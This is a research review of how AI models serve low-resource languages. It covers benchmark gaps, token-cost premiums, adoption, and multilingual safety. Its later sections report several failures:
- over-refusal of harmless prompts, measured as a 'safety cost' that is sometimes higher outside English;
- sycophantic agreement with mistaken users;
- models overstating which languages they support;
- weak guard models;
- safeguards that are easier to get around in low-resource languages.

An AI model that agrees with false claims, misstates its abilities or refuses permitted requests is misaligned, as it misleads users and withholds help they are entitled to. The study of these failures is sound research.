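In high-resource languages, the top four models score within four points of one another. In the low-resource chains, the best model's score drops from 91 to 75 and the next best's from 89 to 44. The share of passages that pass falls even more steeply, from 97.0% to 59.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. No other model has a pass rate above 32.0% in the low-resource chains.

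A single translation into one of these languages is better than those figures suggest, because errors build up along a chain. If each of the five steps preserved a passage well enough 90% of the time, and the failures were independent, 59% of passages would pass all five. But a 10% failure rate is high for a medical leaflet. The chain also doesn't show which language caused the errors.

Skorobogat and colleagues validated the test against LMArena votes and found a rank correlation of 0.94. The votes came from seven well-resourced languages (Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish), so the correlation is little evidence of how well the test works for Quechua. The test can also miss stiff or impolite wording in the middle of a chain if the final English reads well. The researchers did not test any Claude model or OpenAI's leading models, and Google has since released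 Gemini 4, so the best systems of late 2026 may well score above 75.

Informal writing was the hardest category for nearly all the models. On average, the models passed 30.8% of informal passages and 61.5% of those that tested basic meaning and logic. Many smaller languages are used mainly at home and in conversation, so a weakness in casual language affects their speakers more than it affects someone who wants a formal letter in German.

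### Which tasks suffer most

AfroBench is the broadest test of language models on African languages, with 15 tasks in 64 languages. Shikwambane (2026) writes in *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?* that scores rise with the amount of digital text in a language, and that specialised models can beat larger general ones. Her employer, Lelapa AI, helped develop the benchmark and sells specialised models, but at least the finding about digital text agrees with the evidence from training data.

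A shorter version, AfroBench-Lite, covers seven tasks in 14 African languages. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compares nine models on it. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had the highest average score across the African languages.

| Task | English | 14 African languages (average) | African score as share of English |
|---|---|---|---|
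| Recognising what a user wants | 87.8 | 84.4 | 96% |
| Sorting texts by topic | 89.7 | 84.8 | 95% |
| Reading comprehension | 73.9 | 64.8 | 88% |
| Exam knowledge (MMLU) | 71.4 | 60.2 | 84% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 88.5 | 67.5 | 76% |
| Mathematics | 82.4 | 59.9 | 73% |
| Translation | 73.1 | 47.3 | 65% |
| Average | 81.0 | 67.0 | 83% |

The gap is small where the model only has to label a text, and largest in translation, where it has to write in the African language. The gap is also large in mathematics, probably because one misunderstood word can spoil a whole calculation. Each row is only a rough measure of the gap. A much smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, scored 93.7 on English reading comprehension, so GPT-4.1's score of 73.9 may reflect how it formatted its answers. Translation scores measure overlap with a reference translation and aren't exactly comparable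 between languages.

A company that tests its product on sorting customer messages could conclude that it works in Hausa, then find that it writes poor replies. Newer models have surely narrowed these gaps, as they have on exams, but Azime and colleagues give no results for the leading systems of late 2026.

Azime and colleagues also compiled scores by world region for three models from 2024 and 2025, and all three scored lowest overall in African languages. On three tasks that test understanding, GPT-4o averaged 77.5 in African languages, 87.0 in South Asian languages and 93.1 in the languages of western, northern and southern Europe.

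### Speech recognition

Many people speak a language that they rarely or never write, and an assistant is of little use to them unless it can follow speech. Researchers usually measure this with the word error rate,

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words that the system substitutes, deletes and inserts, and $N$ is the number of words the person said. OpenAI's Whisper, an open system from 2022, had an error rate of about 4% in English and about 40% in Swahili on recordings of people reading sentences aloud. In Amharic it was above 100%, which means that the errors outnumbered the spoken words.

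Coverage has grown much wider since then. In November 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, a speech recognition model for more than 1,600 languages, and reported that it got fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of them. No comparable text benchmark covers nearly as many languages. But a 10% character error rate is still high. If the errors fell at random, about four in ten five-letter words would contain one.

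Everyday speech is also harder for speech systems than text read aloud. Shikwambane lists code-switching (moving between languages within a conversation), dialects, local accents and noisy audio among the conditions they have to handle. A low error rate on clean recordings may therefore overstate how well a system serves someone who calls a clinic from a market.

### Languages claimed and languages delivered

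Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, tested how far users can trust a model's answer when they ask which languages it supports. They asked five models to list their supported languages, wording the request in 20 different ways. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each named 187 languages across all the wordings, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite named only 18. Llama 4 Maverick listed between one and 183 languages, depending on the wording.

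Mukherjee and colleagues then had each model write a sentence in every language it had listed, and ran a language classifier on the sentences. For every model, the classifier confirmed fewer languages than the model had listed. Llama's total fell from 183 to 134, and of those 134, only English appeared in all 20 of its lists.

They also gave the models tasks in 203 languages, such as writing a short story, translating a text or writing a program from a description, and told them they could refuse any task they couldn't do reliably. On most tasks the models attempted more than 94% of the requests, often over 98%, and many of the results were wrong. A refusal would have been safer for someone like a hospital administrator who asks for a leaflet in Quechua and, unlike a Quechua speaker, can't see that the translation is bad.

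In longer writing, all five models almost always used the requested language when it was well-resourced, and they differed most in the languages with the least data. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did best in those languages, even though it had listed the fewest languages. A model's account of its own abilities is generated text, so it can overstate or understate them.

The method may have caused some of the failures. Mukherjee and colleagues machine-translated the prompts, so a model may have received a garbled request. The classifier may also have mislabelled some correct answers as a related language. *AfroScope* (2026) reports this error for African languages missing from a classifier's training. But the classifier would also count a poor translation as a success if it was in the right language.

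### Is the problem solving itself?

The rapid improvement on exams suggests that general progress may close the gap without any special effort for smaller languages. Models have also improved on tasks that require writing. Google's Gemma 3 27B passed 2% of the passages in the African round-trip chain, while its successor of similar size, Gemma 4 31B, passed 60%. Developers can download and run both models, so such gains aren't limited to the most expensive products.

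In the South American chain, the pass rate for the same two models rose only from 0% to 4%. Quechua and Guarani each have millions of speakers, and Guarani is an official language of Paraguay, but progress in Swahili, Hausa and Amharic evidently didn't carry over to them. *IrokoBench*, a benchmark for African languages (2024), also warns against generalizing from Swahili, which has far more digital text than most of the continent's 2,000 or so other languages. Swahili and Yoruba are the only sub-Saharan African languages in Anthropic's table.

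Most languages aren't in any of these tests. FLORES-200, the translation benchmark on which several others depend, includes 57 African languages, less than 3% of the continent's total. Azime and colleagues put nearly all the rest in their lowest category of readiness. The broadest text benchmarks cover 200 to 240 languages. Most people have one of those as their first language, so it is reasonable to claim that AI will soon work well for most of humanity. That would still leave out more than 6,000 languages, including nearly all the endangered ones.

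A model may work well in a language it hasn't been tested in, but the few results from the least-resourced languages suggest otherwise. More hopefully, models may come to need much less text. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Later research on other models found that most of the benefit came from the translated examples, not the grammatical explanations. Linguists have published grammars for a few thousand languages, so this approach could extend to far more than the web's 200 languages, but someone who knows each language would still have to check the results.

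## Does AI cost more in other languages, and do fewer people use it?

Developers pay for most AI models by the token, and the same text takes fewer tokens in English than in almost any other language. GPT-5's tokenizer needs about a third more tokens for French than for English, and about six times as many for Amharic. People in countries with low-resource languages use AI less than half as much as people elsewhere, though lower incomes and weaker infrastructure account for most of that difference.

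### How a tokenizer cuts up a sentence

Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, use the string "she shakes shoes" to show how a tokenizer builds its vocabulary by merging frequent pairs. The first merge joins "s" and "h", the second joins the space to "sh", and the third joins "e" and "s". These merges reduce the string from 16 characters, counting spaces, to nine pieces. A tokenizer trained only on that string would split the Swahili word *nyumba* (house) into six letters, because none of its letter pairs appear in the string.

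Most tokenizers start with bytes, the units in which computers store text, and non-Latin scripts need more bytes per character than English. An English letter takes one byte, while a character in the Ethiopic script, which Amharic uses, takes three. The Amharic greeting ሰላም has three characters and therefore nine bytes, so it can take up to nine tokens if the tokenizer hasn't learned to combine those bytes, whereas "Hello" normally takes one token.

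The token premium measures this disadvantage:

$$P = \frac{N_L}{N_{\text{en}}}$$

where $N_L$ is the number of tokens that a text needs in language $L$, and $N_{\text{en}}$ is the number that the same text needs in English. Researchers connected these differences to prices early on. Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, extended an earlier comparison of English and Japanese to 21 more languages and found unequal costs across them.

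Including a modest share of another language in a tokenizer's training text can remove most of the extra tokens that language needs. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, trained small tokenizers on English and French in varying proportions. With no French in the training text, French needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English. With a quarter French, the ratio fell to 1.17. Going from a quarter to three quarters reduced French token counts by only another 2.3% and increased English token counts by 3.8%.

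Equal shares of training text wouldn't remove token premiums altogether. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenizers for 97 languages, each on a single language. Even with the same amount of training text and the same vocabulary size, some languages needed many more tokens than others for the same content. One reason is that most tokenizers never join pieces across a space, and languages differ in how many spaces they use. Allowing joins across spaces narrowed the differences, as did choosing a suitable vocabulary size for each language.

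### Premiums in African languages

In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) compared 11 tokenizers on 19 African languages, using about 1,000 sentences professionally translated into each language. Somide divided each language's tokens per word by the figure for English. The ratio was above 1 for all 209 combinations of language and tokenizer. The lowest was 1.29, for Swahili with the tokenizer of BLOOM, an older multilingual model. The table shows five of the languages. N'Ko is an alphabet that a Guinean teacher invented in 1949 for the Manding languages of West Africa.

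| Tokenizer | Hausa | Yoruba | Zulu | Amharic | N'Ko |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.74 | 2.55 | 2.90 | 9.68 | 8.82 |
| GPT-5 | 1.35 | 1.85 | 2.26 | 7.36 | 8.92 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.72 | 2.35 | 2.87 | 9.67 | 8.82 |
| Llama 4 | 1.51 | 2.15 | 2.58 | 3.05 | 8.86 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.69 | 2.34 | 2.87 | 5.16 | 5.96 |
| Gemma 4 | 1.51 | 2.07 | 2.59 | 2.47 | 8.73 |

Developers can evidently reduce even the largest premiums. Meta cut the premium for Amharic by two thirds between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, when it enlarged the vocabulary from 128,000 tokens to about 200,000 and trained on far more multilingual text. But a large vocabulary helps a language only if some of its tokens cover the language's script. Gemma 4 has the largest vocabulary in the table, yet its premium for N'Ko is no lower than GPT-4's.

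In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) measured premiums for two Indian languages. With the tokenizer that GPT-4o and GPT-5 share, the premium was 5.01 for Odia and 13.72 for Santali. With the tokenizer that the Indian company Sarvam built for its newest models, the premiums were 1.43 and 1.81.

Somide's figures have a weakness, because a word doesn't carry the same amount of meaning in every language. Arnett and colleagues avoid counting by the word for this reason, and mention a single Inuktitut word that means "They wanted to catch a walrus". The premium that determines what people pay is

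$$P = P_{\text{word}} \times \frac{W_L}{W_{\text{en}}}$$

where $P_{\text{word}}$ is Somide's figure and $W_L$ and $W_{\text{en}}$ are the numbers of words in the two versions of the text. Amharic translations have fewer words than the English originals, so the real premium with GPT-5's tokenizer is lower than 7.36. Churchill and Skiena found 5.91 on sentences from the same collection. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, found 6.76 on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

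For languages that use many short words, the correction raises the figure instead. Câmara puts Hausa at 2.15 and Yoruba at 3.14, compared with Somide's 1.35 and 1.85, while Zulu falls from 2.26 to 1.62. Somide's ranking of Latin-script languages is therefore a poor guide to who pays most. Some of the difference comes from the texts. With the same tokenizer, *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found a premium of 2.37 for Yoruba in programming lessons, the highest of the languages tested, even though Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet.

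### What one message costs

Suppose that someone asks GPT-5 a question that takes 100 tokens in English and gets an answer of 400 tokens. In November 2026 OpenAI charged $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, so the exchange costs

$$\frac{100 \times 1.25 + 400 \times 10}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$0.0041$$

At a premium of 5.9, the same exchange in Amharic takes 590 tokens for the prompt and 2,360 for the answer, and costs $0.0243. The user also waits longer, because a model produces its answer one token at a time. Less text fits into the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once.

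The table adds Gemma 4 at the prices Somide recorded in June 2026. Gemma 4's premium for Amharic is about 2.0 after the same correction for word counts. The times are based on an assumed speed of 80 tokens a second, and the last row is based on an assumed context window of 128,000 tokens.

| | English, GPT-5 | Amharic, GPT-5 | English, Gemma 4 | Amharic, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the exchange (US cents) | 0.41 | 2.43 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
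| Time to write the answer | 5 s | 30 s | 5 s | 10 s |
| Text that fits, in English words | 105,000 | 17,800 | 104,000 | 52,000 |

These sums are tiny for one person, who will probably notice the wait more than the price, but they add up for a business. Somide calculated that a bank's assistant answering a million questions a month on GPT-5 would cost $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic, assuming long messages of 1,000 words each way. With the November price and the lower premium, the figures are about $164,000 and $970,000. The real gap may be smaller still, because fixed instructions in English cost the same whatever language the customer uses.

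The choice of model affects the price more than the premium does here, since an Amharic exchange on Gemma 4 costs about a fifth of an English one on GPT-5. Somide suggests that developers can switch to a cheaper tokenizer without expecting worse answers, because premiums and GPT-4o's test scores showed no correlation across 15 African languages ($r = 0.04$). Wolof, for example, had a low premium and the lowest scores, while Amharic scored near the middle. But switching tokenizers means switching models, and the comparison covered only GPT-4o, so it doesn't show whether Gemma 4 answers as well in Amharic as GPT-5 does.

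The difference in cost between languages grows in long conversations. Many applications resend the whole history with every new message, so the total cost grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Some companies also charge a higher rate for long inputs. Serval simulated an AI agent on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose input price doubles beyond 200,000 tokens, with French using 1.41 times as many tokens as English. The French conversation reached the higher price at its 29th turn, 12 turns before the English one. During those 12 turns, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one. The simulation left out caching, a discount for text that the model has already processed.

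Prices per token are also hard to compare between companies because their tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. For one collection of English news, Serval counted 84,000 tokens with the tokenizer of Anthropic's fifth-generation Claude models and 52,000 to 54,000 with the other tokenizers. A developer therefore has to compare what each company charges for the same document.

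### Who pays, and how far falling prices help

Developers pay the premium directly and may pass it on to their customers. People who pay a flat monthly fee for a chatbot aren't charged per token, but the premium can still affect them through usage limits. A limit on tokens or computing runs out about twice as fast in a language with a premium of 2, while a limit on the number of messages doesn't depend on the language.

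Exchange rates also raise the cost of AI in many countries, because most large AI companies charge in dollars. According to Somide, a dollar cost about 900 naira in January 2024 and about 1,360 in June 2026. A Nigerian company whose bill in dollars stayed the same was therefore paying about 50% more in naira.

Falling prices can more than offset the premium in absolute terms. Arimbur and colleagues estimated the monthly cost of a customer-service bot that handles 100,000 chats. On GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, the bot costs about 56,600 rupees in English and 283,600 in Odia. On the newer GPT-5 mini, it costs about 9,400 and 47,300, so an Odia-speaking business using GPT-5 mini pays less than an English-speaking one still using GPT-4o. On Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model, the Odia bot costs only 5,100 rupees. Arimbur and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the answers.

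The ratio between Odia and English is still 5 on both OpenAI models, because English speakers get the price cut too. The remaining disadvantage can be expressed as a delay. If the price of a given quality of answer falls by a factor of $r$ each year, speakers of a language that costs $P$ times as much as English reach any given price $\ln P / \ln r$ years after English speakers. With a tenfold yearly fall, a ratio of 5 amounts to a delay of about eight months, which would matter little to most businesses. But cheaper tokens don't shorten the wait for an answer or make more text fit into the context window. Fixing those problems requires faster models, larger windows or better tokenizers.

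### Do people use AI less where models know the language poorly?

*AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) compares AI use in 147 economies. The researchers work at Microsoft and used its estimates of the share of working-age people who use generative AI. Microsoft bases these estimates on anonymised data about its own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. The researchers sorted languages into high-, mid- and low-resource groups by the amount of web text in FineWeb2, and classified each country by its dominant language. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people in low-resource-language countries used AI, compared with 21.3% elsewhere.

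The low-resource-language countries are also poorer on average. Misra and colleagues therefore gave more weight to comparison countries with similar income per person, electricity, internet access and age structure. This reduced the gap in AI use from 11.4 percentage points to 2.1, so by this estimate language accounts for less than a fifth of the raw difference. Closing the remaining gap would raise AI use in the low-resource-language countries by about 20%, from 10.0% to 12.1%.

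They checked the result with three other methods.

| Method | Estimated gap (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted model for shares (main estimate) | 2.07 | 0.38 to 3.76 |
| Weighting alone | 2.32 | 0.75 to 3.89 |
| Ordinary regression | 1.88 | −0.01 to 3.77 |
| Weighting combined with regression | 1.69 | −0.09 to 3.48 |

Two of the four intervals just barely include zero. The estimates agree in direction and rough size, but they aren't independent confirmations because they all rely on the same countries. After weighting, the comparison group contained only about as much information as 21 equally weighted countries.

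Labelling each country by one language is a bigger problem. Angola, Chad, Benin and the Democratic Republic of the Congo all count as high-resource because of Portuguese or French, although many people there mainly speak other languages. Côte d'Ivoire, where French is also the official language, counts as low-resource. Counting countries like Angola as high-resource probably makes the gap look smaller than it is, because it puts badly served people in the comparison group. Misra and colleagues reported similar or larger gaps when they classified countries in other ways.

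Leaving out literacy and schooling could instead make the effect of language look larger than it is. If people in low-resource-language countries have had less schooling than people in equally rich countries elsewhere, they might use AI less even if it worked perfectly in their language. The comparison also can't show whether people stay away because of poor answers, higher costs or something else. Language probably has a modest effect on AI use, but the size of that effect is very uncertain.

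The evidence on change over time is weaker. The estimated gap was 1.2 points in 2024, with an interval that included zero. In a direct test, the estimated change was 0.08 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.0, which is consistent with no change or with a large change in either direction.

### Adoption in 2026

Microsoft has since published newer figures by world region, not by language. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) covers the period up to March. *微软报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), gives Microsoft's second-quarter figures.

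| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap (points) | South as share of North |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 57% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 57% |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 56% |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 56% |

AI use has grown by roughly a quarter in both regions since early 2025. The gap, which Microsoft describes as widening, has therefore grown in percentage points but barely changed in relative terms.

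Among richer countries, speaking English does not determine how widely people use AI. In early 2026, 31.3% of working-age people in the United States used AI, compared with 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, 47.8% in France and 44.2% in Spain.

Better models in a country's own language may still increase AI use there. Use in South Korea rose from 30.7% in the second half of 2025 to 40.6% by mid-2026, and Microsoft attributes fast growth there and elsewhere in Asia partly to improvements in Asian languages. In Japanese, for example, GPT-3.5 scored 20 points lower than in English on an exam, and GPT-4o scored nine points lower. On a harder version, GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese than in English. These improvements coincided with the growth in use, but the new models also improved in other ways, and Japan introduced national AI policies in the same period. The 15 countries where use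 grew fastest also included El Salvador, where people speak Spanish.

All these figures are estimates, and countries with too little data get a regional average (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools*, 2026). The figures cover only selected AI websites and apps, so they miss AI features inside other software.

### Connections, literacy and keyboards

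Many people can't use AI in any language because they aren't online. Microsoft puts internet access at 90.1% in the Global North and 65.7% in the Global South, and electricity access at 98.1% and 88.9%. If all AI users are online, about 31% of people with internet access use AI in the North and 23% in the South. The South's rate is then 77% of the North's, compared with 56% when people without internet access are included. Basic digital skills are also less common in the South (48.2%) than in the North (70.1%). The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also lists weak management and institutions as constraints.

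Literacy limits use further. More than 700 million adults worldwide can't read and write, and many others learned to read only in the language of their school. Someone in Benin may speak Fon all day but read only French, so a chatbot that writes good Fon would be of little use to them unless it also handled speech.

Typing can be awkward even for people who write their language well. Yoruba marks tone and some vowels with accents and dots that an English keyboard lacks, and people often leave them out. N'Ko needs its own keyboard layout, and a device without a suitable font shows empty boxes. Many Indians type Hindi in Latin letters, often mixed with English.

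With older tokenizers, people had a financial reason to write South Asian languages in Latin letters. Arimbur and colleagues compared the same text in native script and in Latin letters for 12 of these languages. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the Latin version needed between a quarter and about half as many tokens. With GPT-4o's, the two versions needed about the same number in most of the languages, and with Sarvam's newest tokenizer, the native script usually needs fewer.

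## Are people who use smaller languages less well protected?

Speakers of smaller languages usually get weaker protection from AI systems than English speakers do, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the model. In ten African languages, one of OpenAI's 2026 models handles risky requests almost as well as in English, while a small open model from 2024 scores less than half of what it scores in English.

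A safeguard can fail an ordinary user by letting through a harmful answer, such as dangerous health advice, or by refusing or watering down the answer to a harmless question. A system can make both errors more often in one language than in another, and fixing one can make the other worse.

### Why safety training transfers unevenly

Developers do most safety training in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies of how well that training carries over to other languages. Most of the studies that looked into why it carries over poorly traced the problem to pretraining. Safety training mainly improves a model's behaviour in languages the model already handles well, presumably because a model has to recognise a harmful request before it can decline it.

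Developers also have few examples from native speakers of good and bad replies. Under-represented scripts need extra tokens, which may make words harder for a model to interpret. Training a finished model on a new language can weaken its earlier safety training, even if all the new text is harmless. This matters to groups that adapt existing models to African languages. Translating English training sets and tests can soften a threat or lose an insult. Translated tests also leave out harms English speakers wouldn't think of, such as a rumour that is dangerous only in one region's ethnic conflict.

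Some of the safety training does carry over across languages. One study in the review found that the internal pattern behind a refusal is similar across languages, so models may be failing to recognise the harm rather than failing to refuse it. Another, from 2024, found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, but companies have since replaced the models it tested. People who try to get around safeguards also tend to succeed more often in low-resource languages. The review covers only studies published in English, so it may have missed local work.

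### Failed answers that look like refusals

A model that writes a language badly can seem very safe in it. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, in Hausa, one of the most widely spoken languages in West Africa. They gave it 500 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones, and had Google's Gemini judge the answers. The model appeared to refuse every harmful prompt, but Gemini rated the Hausa in 96% of these refusals as low quality, and the model often hadn't engaged with the prompt. Gemini only had to label each answer safe or unsafe, so garbled answers counted as refusals.

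The researchers then trained the model on Hausa safety examples in the usual two stages, first to imitate good replies and then to prefer the better reply in each pair. They used either 3,000 human-corrected examples or those plus 7,000 uncorrected machine translations. All five versions refused every harmful prompt. In the last two columns, partly helpful answers and medium-quality language receive half credit.

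| Version | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness on harmless prompts | Language quality on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% | 25.6% | 2.1% |
| Imitation, 3,000 examples | 40.5% | 18.0% | 23.8% |
| Imitation, then preference training, 3,000 | 11.0% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| Imitation, 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 26.0% | 35.0% |
| Imitation, then preference training, 10,000 | 11.0% | 23.5% | 3.6% |

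Training the model to imitate example replies improved its Hausa but made it refuse far more harmless prompts, probably because the examples were largely refusals. Preference training corrected the excess refusals but undid most of the improvement in Hausa. It rewards only a wider gap in probability between the better reply and the worse one, so it does not reward fluent writing. No version was safe, helpful and fluent at the same time. A stronger model would start with better Hausa, but its refusal rate alone would still be a poor measure of its safety.

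A larger test in *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found failures of this kind in Hausa and nine other African languages. The paper calls them "incidental non-assistance". The test has about 250 situations per language, each set in a particular country and each with two safe and two unsafe prompts. A model wrote the prompts in English, and native speakers labelled them and checked the machine translations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then scored the models' answers from 0 to 100. The table shows some of the results.

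| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The judge and the top-scoring model come from the same company and generation, which may have raised that model's score. The scores are ratings, so a score of 96.7 doesn't mean that 3.3% of answers were dangerous. Still, the differences between models are too large for a biased judge to explain easily. People who depend on small open models because these are cheap or work offline get the least protection.

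Companies often add a guard model, a separate classifier that checks messages for harm. Nearly half of those tested on AfriGuard scored about 53% or less at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones in African languages, when guessing would give about 50%. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful prompts, while most of the others mostly flagged harmless ones. Better training data helped a great deal. A small guard model trained on an expanded version of AfriGuard did about as well as models up to 30 times its size.

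Some of AfriGuard's researchers had earlier assessed which African languages were ready for such tests. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime and colleagues classed 15 languages as fully ready, 10 as mostly ready and 33 as emerging, and put the rest in the lowest category. "Ready" means that researchers could usefully include a language in a safety benchmark, not that AI is safe to use in it. The ranking depends on a language's amount of web text, translation quality and number of speakers, and on whether a country where it is spoken has a national AI policy, as 12 of Africa's 54 countries did. Seven of AfriGuard's ten languages are in the top category, and even Wolof, the least ready, is in the emerging group, so AfriGuard provides little evidence about the languages where protection is probably weakest.

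### What safety training costs people with harmless questions

Someone who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a computer program, but the word "kill" may make a model cautious. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, used questions like this to test whether caution reduces helpfulness more for some users than for others. They compared four open models with versions whose tendency to refuse had been removed. They used 300 harmless but risky-looking prompts in each of six languages: English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-4o translated the prompts, and GPT-5-mini judged which version's answer was more helpful.

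They define the Safety Cost in language $L$ as

$$\text{Cost}_L = P(M_{\text{without}} \succ M_{\text{with}} \mid L)$$

which is the probability that the judge prefers the version without safety behaviour. The extra cost compared with English is $\text{Cost}_L - \text{Cost}_{\text{English}}$. Longer answers can impress a judge, so Yoon and colleagues also repeated the comparison using only pairs of similar length.

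| Model | English | Average of five other languages | Difference (points) | Difference, similar lengths only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.4% | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 | −5.9 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the cost is consistently higher for people who don't use English, but their figures support this for only two of the four models. They attribute Qwen3's lower cost in other languages to safety training having less effect in those languages. When they trained two copies of a smaller Qwen3 model, one of them with English safety data, the cost was again highest in English.

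The word "cost" can also mislead. A figure of 50% means the judge finds the two versions equally helpful. Gemma 3's figures are below 50% in every language, so the judge usually preferred the normal, safety-trained version, but by a smaller margin outside English. Removing a model's tendency to refuse may itself damage its answers, possibly more in some languages than in others. To check this, Yoon and colleagues ran the same comparison on ordinary, harmless prompts. The difference between English and the other languages vanished for Qwen2.5 and fell to 6.2 points for Gemma 3, so roughly a third of Gemma 3's original difference may have little to do with safety.

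Where there was an extra loss of helpfulness, users often wouldn't have noticed it, because a person who reads only one answer can't tell what the model left out. On the prompts closest to the boundary of what a model should refuse, outright refusals explained most of the difference. On the other two sets of prompts, both versions usually answered, and the preferred answer typically had more usable steps or covered more of the question.

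Yoon and colleagues also describe a "double penalty", in which safety training protects people less in a language than in English and also costs them more. They measured protection by how much safety training reduced unsafe answers to harmful requests, and report that most non-English languages face both penalties. In their published figures, however, this holds for nine of the 20 combinations of model and language, and in six of the nine the difference in protection is less than three points. Both problems appear in the figures, but mostly in different models. Gemma 3 had large differences in cost and small ones in protection. Llama 3.3 was nearly the opposite, giving unsafe answers to 16% of harmful requests in Vietnamese and 8% in English, at almost the same cost.

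AI judges and machine-translated prompts could distort such results, and the researchers checked both. One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese compared about 100 pairs of answers. When both the person and the AI judge picked a winner, they agreed 88% to 93% of the time. A second AI judge found similar differences between languages, and native speakers rated the Korean and Chinese translations highly. The researchers didn't do these human checks for Arabic, Thai or Vietnamese. All six languages have tens of millions of speakers or more, so the study can't show what happens in smaller languages such as Quechua or Wolof, where machine translation and AI judges would be less reliable.

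### Agreeing with users who are wrong

Models often tell people what they want to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. It becomes a safety problem when someone is mistaken about a medicine or a drug. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six open models in 38 languages. They gave each model a prompt and two fixed replies, one that agreed with the user and one that declined or disagreed. They used fixed replies instead of letting the models write freely so that they could separate agreement from bad grammar. They counted the reply with the higher average log-probability per token as the model's choice.

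All six models chose the agreeing reply more often in the five least-covered languages, which include Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in high-resource ones. The increase ranged from 11 points for Llama 3.1 8B (24% to 35%) to 36 points for the Indian model Sarvam-M (21% to 57%). Sarvam-M did as well in the middle group, which includes Hindi and Tamil, as in high-resource languages, so training for particular languages evidently helps with those languages. The increase was about as large for dangerous subjects, such as illegal activities, as for harmless ones.

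Shah and colleagues interpret the higher rates as agreement with the user, but guessing is a simpler explanation for many of them. A model that can't tell the two replies apart will choose the agreeing one about half the time, and in the least-covered languages three of the six models averaged between 55% and 57%. Guessing wouldn't explain some rates above 70% for dangerous subjects in Khmer and Lao, but a consistent difference in how the replies were worded might. The study also links sycophancy to tokenizers that split words into many pieces, but it can't separate their effect from that of scarce training data because the same languages usually have both problems.

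A case in Hausa shows that a model's language errors can be dangerous. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language*, Inuwa-Dutse (2025) asked OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b about the health benefits of two products common in northern Nigeria, the insecticide *fiya-fiya* and the rat poison *shinkafar bera*. The model described *fiya-fiya* as the leaves of a nutritious tree and *shinkafar bera* as an edible locust, and gave details of the locust's nutritional content. In a survey of 61 people, 98% knew that the products were toxic, and the rest didn't know the products.

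Inuwa-Dutse blames too little safety training in Hausa. The answers suggest that the model also didn't recognise the product names and treated the questions as being about food. If so, training it to refuse questions about eating poison wouldn't have helped. It needed to recognise the names or respond that they were unfamiliar. The questions were worded as if the products were healthy, and Inuwa-Dutse was looking for failures, so the case doesn't show how often people get such answers. He doesn't report that anyone was harmed. The same model's language score of 6.4 on AfriGuard suggests that its trouble with African languages goes well beyond two product names.

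### Moderation on social platforms

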